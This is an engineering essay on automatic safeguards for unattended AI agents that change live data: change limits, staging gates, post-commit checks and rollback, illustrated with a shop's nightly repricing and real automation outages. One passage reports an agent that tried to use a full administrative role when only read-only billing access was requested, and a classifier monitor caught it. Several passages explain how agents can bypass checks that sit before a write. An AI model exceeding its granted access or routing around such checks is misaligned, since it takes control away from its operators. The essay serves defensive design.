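# Limits on change, staging gates and post-commit assertions for unattended AI agents

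## Unattended agents on live systems, and where automatic checks fit

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling other programs, sending messages or changing records in a database. That is roughly the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Some agents run on a timer with nobody watching, and some of those write directly to systems the public is using. Engineers have three simple ways to catch a bad write. They can limit how far a value may move, hold the change on a separate copy until it meets set conditions, or test the system after the change is in. Engineers used versions of all three on ordinary automation for years before anyone connected a language model to a database.

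### From answering to acting

A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft and fix a wrong price. If an unattended agent writes that price into a shop's database, nobody checks it before the next customer pays it. The database is a live system, meaning that real users or other systems depend on its current state.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives this direct effect on the world as the reason agents need their own safeguards. It says the strength of those safeguards should depend on the stakes, how easily someone can undo the action, and what the agent's design lets it do. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages. A price change is harder to classify, because anyone can reset the price in a second, but that doesn't reverse the card payments and order confirmations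 that already went out at the wrong price. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, but the estimate came from Claude's reading of single tool calls in isolation, so a price update could easily pass as reversible.

The checks discussed here are for agents that write to systems that matter. Many scheduled agents never do. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes one that runs every weekday at about 14:00 UTC, scans source code for structural problems and reports what it finds. If it makes a mistake, a developer reads an incorrect report.

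### Degrees of supervision

An unattended agent pipeline is a scheduled or triggered sequence of steps in which an AI agent acts without a person approving each action. A commercial example is the scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user saves a prompt once, and it then runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when an event occurs in a code repository. The agent can write to outside services that the user has connected, and a separate model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other programs, argues that because nobody may be there to answer a question during a run, the operator has to set the limits beforehand, and a run that cannot finish has to report its failure clearly.

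Supervision comes in degrees. Apache Magpie's *Lesson 9 — Agentic and autonomous work*, a teaching text for people who maintain software projects, sets out four:

- **Supervised:** a person approves each meaningful step.
- **Supervised in batches:** a person approves a plan, and the agent carries it out, pausing only for surprises.
- **Autonomous within a fence:** the agent does the whole task inside hard limits.
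- **Scheduled and unattended:** a trigger starts the run, and someone looks at the result later.

Even at the last of these, Apache Magpie recommends that the agent leave a list of proposed changes for a person to approve in the morning. That is sound advice where the changes can wait and the list is short. Many operators have urgent changes and long lists, or decide against this review even when it is feasible.

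Agent tasks now commonly start without a user. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 1.42 million tasks from two weeks of traffic on a large commercial agent platform. Automated activation started 35.8% of them, about half a million. These tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day and night, and the median one was active for 7.6 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to step in. Among recurring tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every 30 minutes, and a faulty job repeating every 30 minutes would run 16 times in an eight-hour night.

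A task that starts itself does not necessarily change a live system, though, and the evidence that such tasks do is weaker. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a survey of 140 people by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let some changes into production (the live system) on automated evaluation alone, and another 24% were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, but the two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers, so the increase is somewhat uncertain. The 32% is still decent evidence that the practice has spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

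### Ten thousand prices a night

Suppose an online shop has 10,000 products. Every night at two o'clock, an agent collects the suppliers' data, works out the new prices and writes them to the shop's database. The shop uses a language model to read the data because suppliers send it in different forms. One quotes prices per case of twelve, another sends scanned PDFs with decimal commas, and a third mentions in a covering note that the spring discount ended on Friday. A plain script would be enough if they all sent the same spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a similar real agent at Adobe, which builds and verifies pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Adobe's engineers review the finished changes, whereas the shop's agent writes its prices while everyone is asleep.

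It can go wrong in at least three ways.

Suppose a shop sells a kettle for €24.90. The scan of a supplier's PDF turns "24,90" into "2,490", the agent treats the comma as a decimal point, and the kettle goes on sale at €2.49. If 300 people buy one overnight, the shop is €6,723 short.

The shop keeps a second database for trade customers, with the same layout and prices 15% lower. One night a wrong setting sends the trade prices, all of them correct, to the retail database.

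**A slow upward drift.** Each night the agent adds a 1% delivery surcharge to the shop's current price, even though the previous night's run already added it. The kettle costs €25.15 after one night, which nobody would question. After thirty nights it costs €33.56, and after seventy the price has doubled.

### The life of one write

Suppose the supplier raises the kettle's price and the agent, working correctly this time, wants to move it from €24.90 to €25.60.

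The write begins as a proposal that gives the product number, the new price and preferably a reason. In a careful design, the agent can only propose. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes this arrangement for agents that work on code repositories. The agent has only read access and requests an action in a structured format, and a separate job with write permission carries out the request only after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explicitly assumes that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't, and one of its four principles is to "stage and vet all writes". The separation matters because a price agent that holds the database password can bypass any check that comes before the write.

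The next check is the change limit, a rule that a quantity may not move more than a set amount from its baseline without an exception. The baseline is the earlier value, here €24.90. The check needs the baseline, the proposed price and the permitted movement, and it should read the baseline directly from the shop's database. If a confused agent supplies both the old price and the new one, it can get both wrong in the same direction, and the change will then appear to be within the limit. A 20% limit allows the rise to €25.60 but blocks the decimal slip, which is a fall of 90%.

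The trade prices would get through that rule, since each is only 15% below its baseline. Staging lets the shop see the whole night's work together. The agent's changes go to a proposed-change branch, an isolated copy or record that leaves the live prices untouched, and a program produces a state diff, a list of everything that would differ afterwards. A staging gate is the set of conditions this list must meet before the changes go live. Checking these conditions requires the complete list, the name of the destination database, and some idea of what a normal night looks like. Ten thousand prices falling by 15% at once would be abnormal, as would a trade price file headed for the retail database.

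Then the system commits the change, which makes it permanent and visible to customers. Commits can fail halfway. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* points out that a network failure during a software release to a group of machines can leave some changed and others not, though people tend to treat such releases as all or nothing. The shop could end up with 6,000 new prices and 4,000 old ones, or with a correct database and a website that still displays yesterday's prices.

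Only a test that looks at the live system can find this. A post-commit assertion is an automatic test of the live state, run after the change. It needs permission to read that state, preferably by the same route a customer takes, and a statement of what must be true. For example, the kettle's page must display €25.60, and the shop must still list 10,000 products, none of them priced at zero. Google built a tool of this type called Prodtest, which checked running services with the kind of small automatic tests that programmers write for their code. Google's engineers also set alerts for large-scale damage, such as half of a dataset vanishing after an update.

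The agent's own account of an overnight run is a poor substitute for automatic checks. Anthropic's scheduled tasks mark a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked network requests and work the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript. Testing the agent before release can also miss failures. Plumb reports that in the VentureBeat survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and similar features before deployment had, within a year, seen at least one pass and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

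If the assertion fails, the last stage is rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. This requires a saved copy of the earlier prices. For effects that rollback cannot undo, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect, such as a refund to a customer who overpaid. The amount of repair depends on the blast radius, which is how much of the system one faulty action can damage. For prices, it also depends on the time between the commit and the rollback, because customers keep placing orders during it.

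The 1% drift passes through all these stages. Each change is small, the nightly list looks normal, and the website displays the price the agent intended. Catching the drift requires comparing prices over a longer period, for instance with the price a month ago.

### What "cheap" means

A check counts as simple here if it consists of a few lines of ordinary code, calls no AI model, always gives the same answer for the same data, and works without any understanding of what the agent intended. The 20% limit uses one main comparison, `abs(new - old) > 0.2 * old`, which a computer can run ten thousand times in well under a second. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal agents, similarly recommends running a scheduled job as a plain script, with no model, if someone can write out its logic in full. The agent needs a model to read the suppliers' files, but a plain script can check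 the resulting numbers.

A limit that ignores intention sometimes blocks a correct change. If a supplier really does halve the price of a kettle, the limit stops the new price, which is a false alarm. A check that gives the same answer every time also repeats its mistakes. Google recounts how its engineers once left the first disk unused on the machines of a very large storage cluster to make them respond faster. A year later, an automatic rule wiped all of those machines because it treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. The rule was simple, fast and perfectly consistent, but its writers' assumption about the disk was wrong. The data survived in other live copies.

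If a person approved each action instead, 10,000 prices at five seconds each would take almost fourteen hours, and the person would stop checking carefully long before the end. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic later found that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial setting, so a shop owner would presumably refuse more often, but I would expect the owner's refusal rate to fall too. In the same data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual actions. People seem to look harder at a whole proposal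 than at a series of separate actions, which favours showing them a state diff if they are to see anything.

A second model can also monitor the agent and block actions that look dangerous. On the same commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%, far more than the testers did, and its performance stayed level as sessions grew longer. However, the company was testing its own product, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. In return, a model can check, to some extent, whether an action fits its purpose. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. A limit on price changes would not have caught that. But a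 model reading the transcript may miss the kettle priced at €2.49, because the agent copied the number correctly from the scan, whereas a simple comparison with yesterday's price is enough to stop it.

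## What a limit on change is

There are several ways to measure how far a proposed change moves a system from its baseline, and the shop with 10,000 prices needs more than one. The kettle at €2.49 is one large price change, the trade price list is many small ones, and the nightly surcharge is a small change that keeps repeating.

### One value in one write

The step limit applies to one value in one write. If the live price is *old* and the agent proposes *new*, the write may go ahead when

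`|new − old| / max(|old|, floor) ≤ r`

Here *r* is the largest permitted relative change, and the floor is a small fixed amount in the same unit as the price. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so the rule covers both rises and falls. With *r* at 20% and a floor of €1, the kettle's price of €24.90 may change by up to €4.98, to between €19.92 and €29.88. The supplier's rise to €25.60 is within that range, but the misread €2.49 is far below it. The right value for *r* depends on how much correct prices move.

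Without the floor, the rule divides by the old price, which causes problems when that price is zero or close to it. A free sample at €0.00 causes a division by zero. A washer that costs €0.04 can't go up by even a cent, because a cent is 25% of its price. With a floor of €1, the program treats everything cheaper than €1 as if it cost €1, so each of those prices can move by up to 20 cents. The drawback is that the washer can now jump to €0.24, six times its old price, and anything that costs 20 cents or less can fall to zero. A shop that sells a lot of washers should set the floor lower, and probably add a separate rule that no price may be zero.

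A relative limit also treats rises and falls differently, which matters once *r* gets large. A misplaced decimal point either raises a price by 900% or lowers it by 90%, so a limit of 95% would stop a kettle's price from changing from €24.90 to €249 but allow a change to €2.49. If prices are always positive, the shop can limit the ratio instead and require the new price to lie between *old* ÷ 1.2 and *old* × 1.2.

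Whether a check tests for changes to block or changes to allow also matters. Many programming languages represent the result of a failed calculation as NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number gives false. A program that blocks a price when `abs(new - old) > 0.2 * old` therefore lets NaN through, while one that allows a price only when the change is at most 20% blocks it.

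### Whole runs, long periods and unfinished work

The trade price list passes a 20% step limit, but a batch limit would stop it. A batch limit caps the number of records, *k*, that one run may alter or delete, either as a count (*k* ≤ 1,000) or as a share of the *N* records that existed before the run (*k*/*N* ≤ 10%). The trade list would alter all 10,000 of the shop's prices, which exceeds both caps. If about 400 prices change on a normal night, both caps would allow that run, even if one of the changes set the kettle's price to €2.49.

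Whoever writes the batch limit has to define what counts as one run. If the limit applies to each request separately, an agent whose 10,000 changes are refused can split them into ten requests, send them one after another, and make all the changes anyway. Applying the limit to the total number of changes since midnight prevents this.

A cumulative limit compares the new price with an older baseline, such as the price 30 days ago, and allows a larger movement, say 25%. If the agent adds a 1% surcharge every night to one supplier's 300 products, a €24.90 kettle reaches about €31 after 22 nights, and the limit stops the next rise. Because this limit measures only net movement, it allows an agent to switch the kettle's price between €24.90 and €28.00 every night, though customers see a different price each day. To detect this, the program can add up the sizes of all the movements, which total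 €93 over 30 nights, nearly four times the kettle's original price.

A concurrency limit caps how many changes may be unfinished at once. It suits slow operations, such as restarting servers, better than price changes, which a database makes almost instantly. The shop can still use one if it counts a price as unfinished until a test finds it on the product page. With a limit of 500 unconfirmed prices, the run would halt after 500 writes instead of 10,000 if the website had stopped updating. None of the three pricing errors would trip this limit, because the website would still display the wrong prices.

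### Ranges, quotas and permissions

Most systems already have other kinds of limits, and people easily mistake them for change limits.

A fixed permitted range, such as €1 to €500 for any product, has no baseline to compare a new value with. A kettle at €2.49 is inside the range, and the 1% surcharge could run for ten months before the price reached €500. A fixed cap contributed to a large outage at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its machines load a new file every few minutes listing the traits ("features") that a model uses to tell bots from people. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it accepted at most 200. After a change to database permissions, the query behind the file began to return duplicate rows, the file went over 200 features, and the software crashed. A change limit that compared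 each new file with the previous one and rejected growth of more than 50% would have blocked the file at about 90 features. If Cloudflare had run this check where the file was produced, no machine would have loaded the bad version.

A quota on calls limits how often a program can send requests, regardless of what each request does. Google's Directory API, which programs use to manage an organisation's accounts, allows up to five user deletions per second. At that rate, a faulty program can delete a company's 400 accounts in 80 seconds. A quota on database commands is even weaker, since a single command can change 10,000 prices.

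A permission determines whether the agent may perform a type of action. The price agent needs permission to change prices, and the same permission covers a 1% change and a 90% change.

| Rule | Kettle at €2.49 | Trade prices in the retail shop | 1% added every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit of 20% | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Batch limit of 1,000 prices a night | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
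| Cumulative limit of 25% in 30 days | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it on night 23 |
| Concurrency limit of 500 unconfirmed prices | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fixed range of €1 to €500 | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it on night 302 |
| Quota of five writes per second | Misses it | Spreads it over 33 minutes | Misses it |
| Permission to change prices | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

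### Google's constraint service

Google has had a central service for rules like these since 2009. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, a 2018 conference talk by Perot and Schulman, introduces it with two accidents. In one, an engineer wanted to send a single rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of material close to the users who request it, to a process that erases disks. A bug in a query selected every machine in the network, and the process erased them all. Users' queries slowed down, Google's internal network became congested, and engineers spent two days on the clean-up. According to notes on Google's reliability handbook by Coding Blocks, a programming podcast, the run that erased the network was a repeat. It found no machines left to erase, and the software treated the empty set as every machine.

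The other accident began with a script for retiring old network switches. The data it relied on had changed, so it matched all of Google's tunnelling load balancers, which handled traffic entering the datacenters. The script sent them all to be decommissioned. They kept working only because the order never reached the machines.

The two bugs had little in common, so fixing one would not have prevented the other. But both took far too many machines out of service at once, and Google built its check around that. Before acting, a program calls `Check(Entity, Intent)`, specifying the entity to act on and the intended action. The service gathers data about the entity, finds and evaluates the constraints that apply, and returns yes or no with a reason. It refuses the request if any constraint fails and records the approval if all pass. It needs that record to enforce limits over time, such as how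 many machines can leave service in an hour.

Perot and Schulman describe five patterns of constraint, each with an example:

- A rate limit: at most 1% of the tunnelling load balancers in a datacenter may go to be decommissioned per hour.
- A concurrency limit: at most 5% of the content delivery machines in a datacenter may be rebooting at once.
- A policy check: a machine may reboot only if it has no virtual machines running on it.
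- A health check: nothing may disrupt Google's web search if its on-call engineer has had an alert recently.
- Automatic braking: upgrades to network switches stop if recent upgrades broke some.

Only the rate and concurrency limits restrict the amount of change. The policy check is closer to a conditional permission. The health check and the brake depend on the state of the live system, so they are more like post-commit assertions, except that their result governs the next change.

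The 1% rule mostly slows the damage. In a datacenter with 200 load balancers, it allows two removals an hour, so the faulty script would need 100 hours, a little over four days, to remove them all. Somebody should notice before then. With 50 load balancers, 1% is half a machine, so a program that rounds down would never let anyone remove one. The rule therefore needs a minimum of one removal an hour, for much the same reason that the price formula needs a floor.

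### Five hundred deletions in a company of 400

Many organisations keep a master list of staff on their own servers and copy it regularly to a cloud service, which creates and deletes accounts to match. Microsoft's tool for this, Entra Connect Sync, has a batch limit that is on by default and refuses any export with more than 500 deletions. The tool counts the deletions before making any, so when there are too many it stops with every account still in place and emails an administrator. The usual cause is that somebody has renamed a department in the directory, which takes everyone in it out of the synchronisation's scope.

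The default limit of 500 does very little for an organisation of 400 people, because a wrong setting could delete every user account without reaching it. (The limit also counts groups and other objects, so deleting the entire directory might still exceed it.) At a university with 100,000 accounts, 500 is half a percent, and removing the graduates each summer would presumably exceed the limit every year. Microsoft advises administrators to set a figure that fits the size of their organisation, so the default matters most where they haven't done so.

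A limit set as a percentage adjusts to the size of the organisation. Google's *Use limits with GCDS* describes a tool that can calculate the limit from the number of users it finds in the organisation's Google account. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, uses a default of 20%. According to Okta's *Import safeguards*, an import stops if it would remove more than that share of users from their apps. In a company of 400 where everyone uses the app, the limit is 80 people.

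Percentage limits are awkward with small numbers, though, and Okta applies its app-level safeguard only to apps with more than 100 users. Even above that size, ordinary events can trigger the safeguard. 9up76, in *high user amount offboarding help*, describes an import that would have removed 120 of 173 app assignments, or 69.4%. The departures were real, and the administrator needed to process them. Okta had paused all of the organisation's imports, and the advice in reply was to turn the safeguard off temporarily.

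A combined rule avoids the worst of both:

`k ≤ max(m, min(K, p × N))`

Here *K* is a fixed cap, *p* a share, and *m* a small number of deletions that is always acceptable. With *K* at 500, *p* at 20% and *m* at 5, the rule allows five deletions in a firm of ten people, 80 in the company of 400 and 500 at the university. It would still have stopped the 120 removals. That seems right to me, since losing two thirds of all assignments is worth checking with someone, even if they then approve it.

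### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a supplier's file arrives empty. If the agent concludes that the supplier no longer sells anything, it will try to delete that supplier's products, and a batch limit on deletions will stop it if there are enough products to exceed the limit. If the software treats an empty list as "no restriction", as it did when Google erased its content delivery network, the run will affect everything. In a case like Google's, a batch limit helps only if it counts the machines about to lose their data, because the list itself has zero entries, which passes any limit. The agent may also do nothing. Because no prices change, the run passes every change limit, and the shop keeps selling at last month's prices. Only a rule with a minimum catches that, such as an alert when a supplier has sent no usable file for three days.

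Partial lists are harder to spot than empty ones. In January 2026 the networking company Tailscale found that its synchronisation with Google's user directory was deleting users by mistake. Tailscale's *Google Sync User Deletions* (2026) provisionally attributes the deletions to inconsistent responses from Google's interface. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends comparing each new input with the previous one, for example by raising an alert if a configuration is some percentage smaller than the last. This is a change limit on the automation's input, and the shop could apply the same test to each supplier's file before the agent reads it.

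A change of unit can make the step limit block correct changes or pass wrong ones. If the shop's developers decide to store prices in cents, the kettle's price goes from 24.90 to 2,490, an increase of 9,900%, and the limit blocks 10,000 correct changes. If an agent writes dollar amounts into a column of euros, at a rate of $1.10 to the euro, every price rises by 10% and passes the step limit. The batch limit catches this error because all the prices change at once. A better remedy is to store the unit with each number and refuse to compare values whose units differ. Someone then has to plan the move to cents as a conversion.

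The formula also works only if the old value is right. Suppose the kettle went on sale at €2.49 by mistake, before the shop had any limits. The next night the agent reads the supplier's file correctly and proposes €24.90, but the limit blocks the correction because it is a 900% rise. Reaching €24.90 in steps of 20% would take 13 nights. Okta's safeguard for entitlements (roles and licences within an app) has a related gap. The first import after an administrator switches it on sets the baseline and cannot trigger the limit, so any errors in that import become part of the baseline for later ones. One defence is to use the last verified value as the baseline. A fixed range for each product category also helps, because a rule that kettles cost between €10 and €200 works even when every past price is wrong. New products need a range anyway, because they have no past price.

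Swapped prices are the hardest errors for limits to catch. Suppose the agent mixes up two rows, so that the kettle gets the toaster's price of €27.90 and the toaster gets the kettle's price of €24.90. The shop's average and total prices stay the same, so a limit on the average would miss the error however many pairs the agent swapped. The step limit checks each product separately, but it allows both changes because the kettle's price moved by only 12% and the toaster's by 11%. It would have caught a swap between the kettle and an €89 coffee machine. Among these limits, only the batch limit can catch swaps between similar prices, and only when there are enough of them. To catch a smaller number, the shop has to compare each price with the supplier's figure for that product number.

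Net totals hide the same kind of error in a staff directory. A run that deletes 300 accounts and creates 300 new ones leaves the headcount unchanged. A batch limit should therefore count the individual records a run touches, by identifier, instead of comparing totals before and after.

### What happens on a breach

When a change exceeds its limit, the system can stop the whole batch, apply only the part within the limit, or keep using the last good value.

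Microsoft's and Google's directory tools both stop the whole batch, which makes the result easy to understand because nothing has changed. A user in the forum thread *Do nothing when more then 50% is changed*, about the file-copying program rclone, argues for this because a program that does nothing is easier to discover than one that works partially. But in the shop, a single misread kettle would hold up 399 correct prices.

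Applying the changes that pass is probably the best choice when one price out of 400 is bad, but it becomes dangerous when many changes fail together. Suppose the trade discounts varied between 10% and 30% instead of being 15% everywhere. A step limit of 20% would block the deepest discounts and let the others through, although the whole list was wrong. A high number of breaches suggests that the changes that passed may also be wrong. The shop could hold back individual prices when fewer than ten breach the limit and stop the entire run when ten or more do. Linked changes also have to be applied or blocked together. If the price of a set of pans goes up but the increases for the individual pans are blocked, customers will buy the pans separately.

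Stopping a run partway through is worse than checking its size before it starts. s3rm-rs, a tool that deletes files from Amazon's storage service, cancels its run once it reaches a set number of deletions. By then that many files are gone, and they are just the ones it reached first. This does cap the damage as a last resort, but a tool that can count deletions beforehand, as Microsoft's does, can detect that a run would delete too much before it deletes anything.

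Google generally recommends that a system receiving implausible input continue in its previous state, raise an alert and wait for a person to approve the new data. Cloudflare's software did not do this when the oversized file arrived. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older version stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. Service mostly recovered once engineers restored an earlier file, about three hours after the first errors. If the software had kept using the previous file, Cloudflare would have avoided most of the disruption.

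Old values kept after a breach can go stale, as they can in Eureka, a registry that Netflix built so that its services could find one another. Each running copy of a service sends the registry a regular signal, and the registry normally removes copies that stop signalling. If a large share stop at once, a network fault is a likelier explanation than that many copies failing together, so Eureka enters "self-preservation mode" and stops removing any. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, gives the threshold as 85% of the expected signals, so a group of 100 copies enters the mode when 16 stop signalling, and a group of five when just one does. The user who started the thread *Instances not being removed from Eureka* (2013) had found dead copies still in the list hours later, and a Netflix engineer suggested that the small number of copies might be the reason. A shop that keeps yesterday's prices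 after a breach needs to know how long it can safely do so, because a day is usually fine but a month may mean selling below cost.

In an unattended run, whatever happens automatically stands until morning, when someone has to decide what to do next. Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention*, which covers a related synchronisation tool, describes how the administrator reviews the held deletions and either allows them or fixes the cause and restarts the job. Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* explains how the administrator can cancel the suspect import and resume the others.

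### Measuring the effect, from outside the agent

Consider a database command that cuts prices by 15% for supplier number 12:

`UPDATE prices SET price = price * 0.85 WHERE supplier = 12`

The command alters 40 prices with its `WHERE` condition and 10,000 if the agent leaves that condition out. Both versions are valid and need the same permission, and a filter that searches for dangerous words finds none in either. Google gives a similar example from its own administration tools, where a wrong scope selector in an otherwise ordinary command can stop several user-facing services. The scale of a change is even harder to judge from the text of a script. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data. A mistake with wildcards and variables makes the script affect every machine, even though their names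 appear nowhere in it.

In October 2025, a routine deletion led to an outage at Amazon's cloud business. DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services, depends on address records that tell other programs which machines to contact, and automation updates those records by applying successive plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that one worker program checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into long delays. By the time it applied its plan, a newer one was in place, which it overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the older plan as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. A limit on how many addresses one write may remove would plausibly have blocked this deletion, if it had covered the clean-up process as well as the programs that apply plans.

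The same outage shows why the check and the write should be a single operation. The worker made a sensible comparison, but the result was out of date by the time it acted. If the prices are in a database, the shop can avoid this with a transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. The program locks the relevant prices, makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the old values and commits only if they are within limits. Where transactions are unavailable, the next best option is a dry run that lists the intended changes, though the live data may change before the real run.

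Counting operations can also exaggerate the effect of a run. *Bisync --max-delete behavior conflicts with --track-renames during directory renames* describes an rclone run that aborted because of "too many deletes" after a user renamed a folder. The program counted nine files out of ten as deletions before matching them to the same files under the new folder name, although no files would have been lost. The user could force the run only by overriding the limit altogether. A narrow count can also miss real losses. Microsoft warns that its threshold for groups protects the groups from deletion but not their members, so a run that emptied every group would pass.

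All of this has to happen outside the agent. Google routes risky administrative commands through a proxy, a program that checks a request and passes it on, and configures the target systems to refuse direct connections except in emergencies. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never change a price by more than 20%" is much weaker, because the agent that misreads the scan may also misjudge the percentage or lose count of its earlier changes when it restarts. Two agents that each stay under 1,000 changes can together make nearly 2,000, so only a shared counter can enforce the limit across both. Czapiński and Wolafka want central checks at Google for this reason, so that separate systems don't reboot a large part of the fleet at once.

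*Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, recommends building an update system that can run as fast as anyone might ever need and keeping the rules about its speed separate, so that operators can raise a limit in an emergency without rewriting the system. In the shop, someone can similarly relax the price limit for a planned sale without changing the agent's prompt.

A central check can itself go wrong. Google lists the proxy's configuration as a possible source of errors, and the proxy as a single point of failure. Perot and Schulman's team tests the constraint service's rules before use, releases changes to them slowly and keeps a "Big Red Button" for emergencies. The shop at least needs to decide what to do if the check crashes overnight. For prices, the safe choice is to treat a missing answer as a refusal and keep yesterday's prices.

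## Choosing the limit: false alarms, missed errors and slow drift

The 20% step limit used so far is only a round number. The shop can find a better limit by looking at how far its correct prices have moved in the past.

### Reading a limit off past changes

The shop logs about 400 price changes on a normal night, or about 146,000 a year. It sorts these by size, ignoring direction, and picks a quantile, which is the size that all but a chosen share of the changes stay within. Suppose 99% of the changes were no larger than 12%, 99.6% no larger than 20%, and 99.9% no larger than 35%. A limit of 35% would have stopped 146 correct changes in the year, or two every five nights. A limit of 20% would have stopped 584, or 1.6 a night. Next year's rates should be similar if prices keep moving in the same way.

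A single product has too little price history to set a limit with a low false-alarm rate. If past and future changes come from the same distribution, the chance that the next change is larger than all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties. If a kettle's price has changed six times, the next change has a one in seven chance of being the largest yet. A limit set at the largest past change needs 999 past changes to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the shop has to pool products that behave alike, such as all its small kitchen appliances.

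The log also has to contain few errors. If one in 500 past changes was a decimal slip, the 99.9% quantile falls among the slips, at a change of 90% or more, and a limit set there will let the next slip through.

Even with a clean log, setting the limit by a quantile controls only false alarms. The 35% limit stops the kettle at €2.49 but allows any wrong price within 35% of the old one. To estimate how many errors get through, the shop can copy last month's prices, insert mistakes of the kind the agent makes, and count how many pass.

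### Why standard deviations mislead

Many monitoring tools instead set the limit at three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far values typically are from the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about three in a thousand are more than 3σ from the mean.

Price changes usually have heavier tails than a bell curve, so large moves are more common than it predicts. Suppose 98% of the shop's changes are routine, with a σ of 2%, and the other 2% are promotions starting or ending, which move a price by 30% in either direction. The σ of the mixture is √(0.98 × 2² + 0.02 × 30²), or about 4.7%, which puts the three-σ limit at 14%. This limit stops every promotional change, so a night of 400 changes produces eight false alarms where the bell curve predicts one. It is also loose for routine changes, at seven times their own σ.

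Chebyshev's inequality applies to any distribution with a finite standard deviation (σ). At most 1/*k*² of the values lie *k* or more standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 3σ could produce up to 11% false alarms. Guaranteeing at most 0.1% requires a limit of 31.6σ, which is 148% for this shop. That limit would never catch a price drop, because no price can fall by more than 100%.

Cavallo (2018), in *Scraped Data and Sticky Prices*, collected daily prices from online retailers in five countries and found fewer price changes close to zero than earlier research had. The difference arose entirely because the earlier data contained averages over time and estimates for missing prices. A shop that uses weekly average prices would also see small changes that never happened, and would probably set its limit too low.

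The 3σ rule also works poorly for small counts. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute, gives the example of a count that averages 0.8. If the shop deletes an average of 0.8 products a night, the upper 3σ limit is 3.48, so four deletions set off an alarm. Chance alone produces four or more deletions about once in 110 nights, whereas once in 741 would be expected under a bell curve.

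The σ must also be measured over the same length of time as the change it is compared with. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) examines a detector of news-driven price jumps in stock-index futures. The detector's threshold was set at ten standard deviations, but it took σ from one-second movements and applied it to two-minute movements, which are typically about eleven times larger (the square root of 120). The real threshold was therefore less than one standard deviation of two-minute movements, and the detector fired on 36% of windows that contained only random movement. The shop would make the same mistake if it took σ from nightly changes and used it for a 30-day limit.

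Seasonal jumps cause problems for limits based on either σ or quantiles. A limit that produces 146 false alarms a year may produce nearly all of them on the night before Black Friday, when the shop most needs its new prices. If the pattern repeats weekly, the shop can compare each Friday with the previous one. Annual sales are harder to handle because five years of records contain only five Black Fridays, so it is simpler to schedule a temporary limit for each planned sale.

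### Ten thousand checks a night

Even a low false-alarm rate per price can produce many false alarms across a whole catalogue. Suppose the shop starts importing most of its stock and reprices all 10,000 products every night to follow the exchange rate. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each price, it should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a night. If the prices move independently, the chance of a night with none is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, which is about one night every 60 years.

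Prices don't move independently, because one supplier's increase or a jump in the exchange rate affects hundreds of them together. The average is still ten alarms a night, but they bunch up, so more nights are quiet and a few have very many.

Most of these alarms will be false even if the limit catches every error. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

`precision = π × T / (π × T + (1 − π) × F)`

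Here *π* is the share of prices that are wrong, *T* the share of wrong prices that the limit stops, and *F* the share of correct prices that it stops. If two prices in 10,000 are wrong and the limit stops both, there are two real alarms and ten false ones that night, so precision is one in six. If a misread file instead makes 500 prices wrong and the limit stops them all, precision is 98%.

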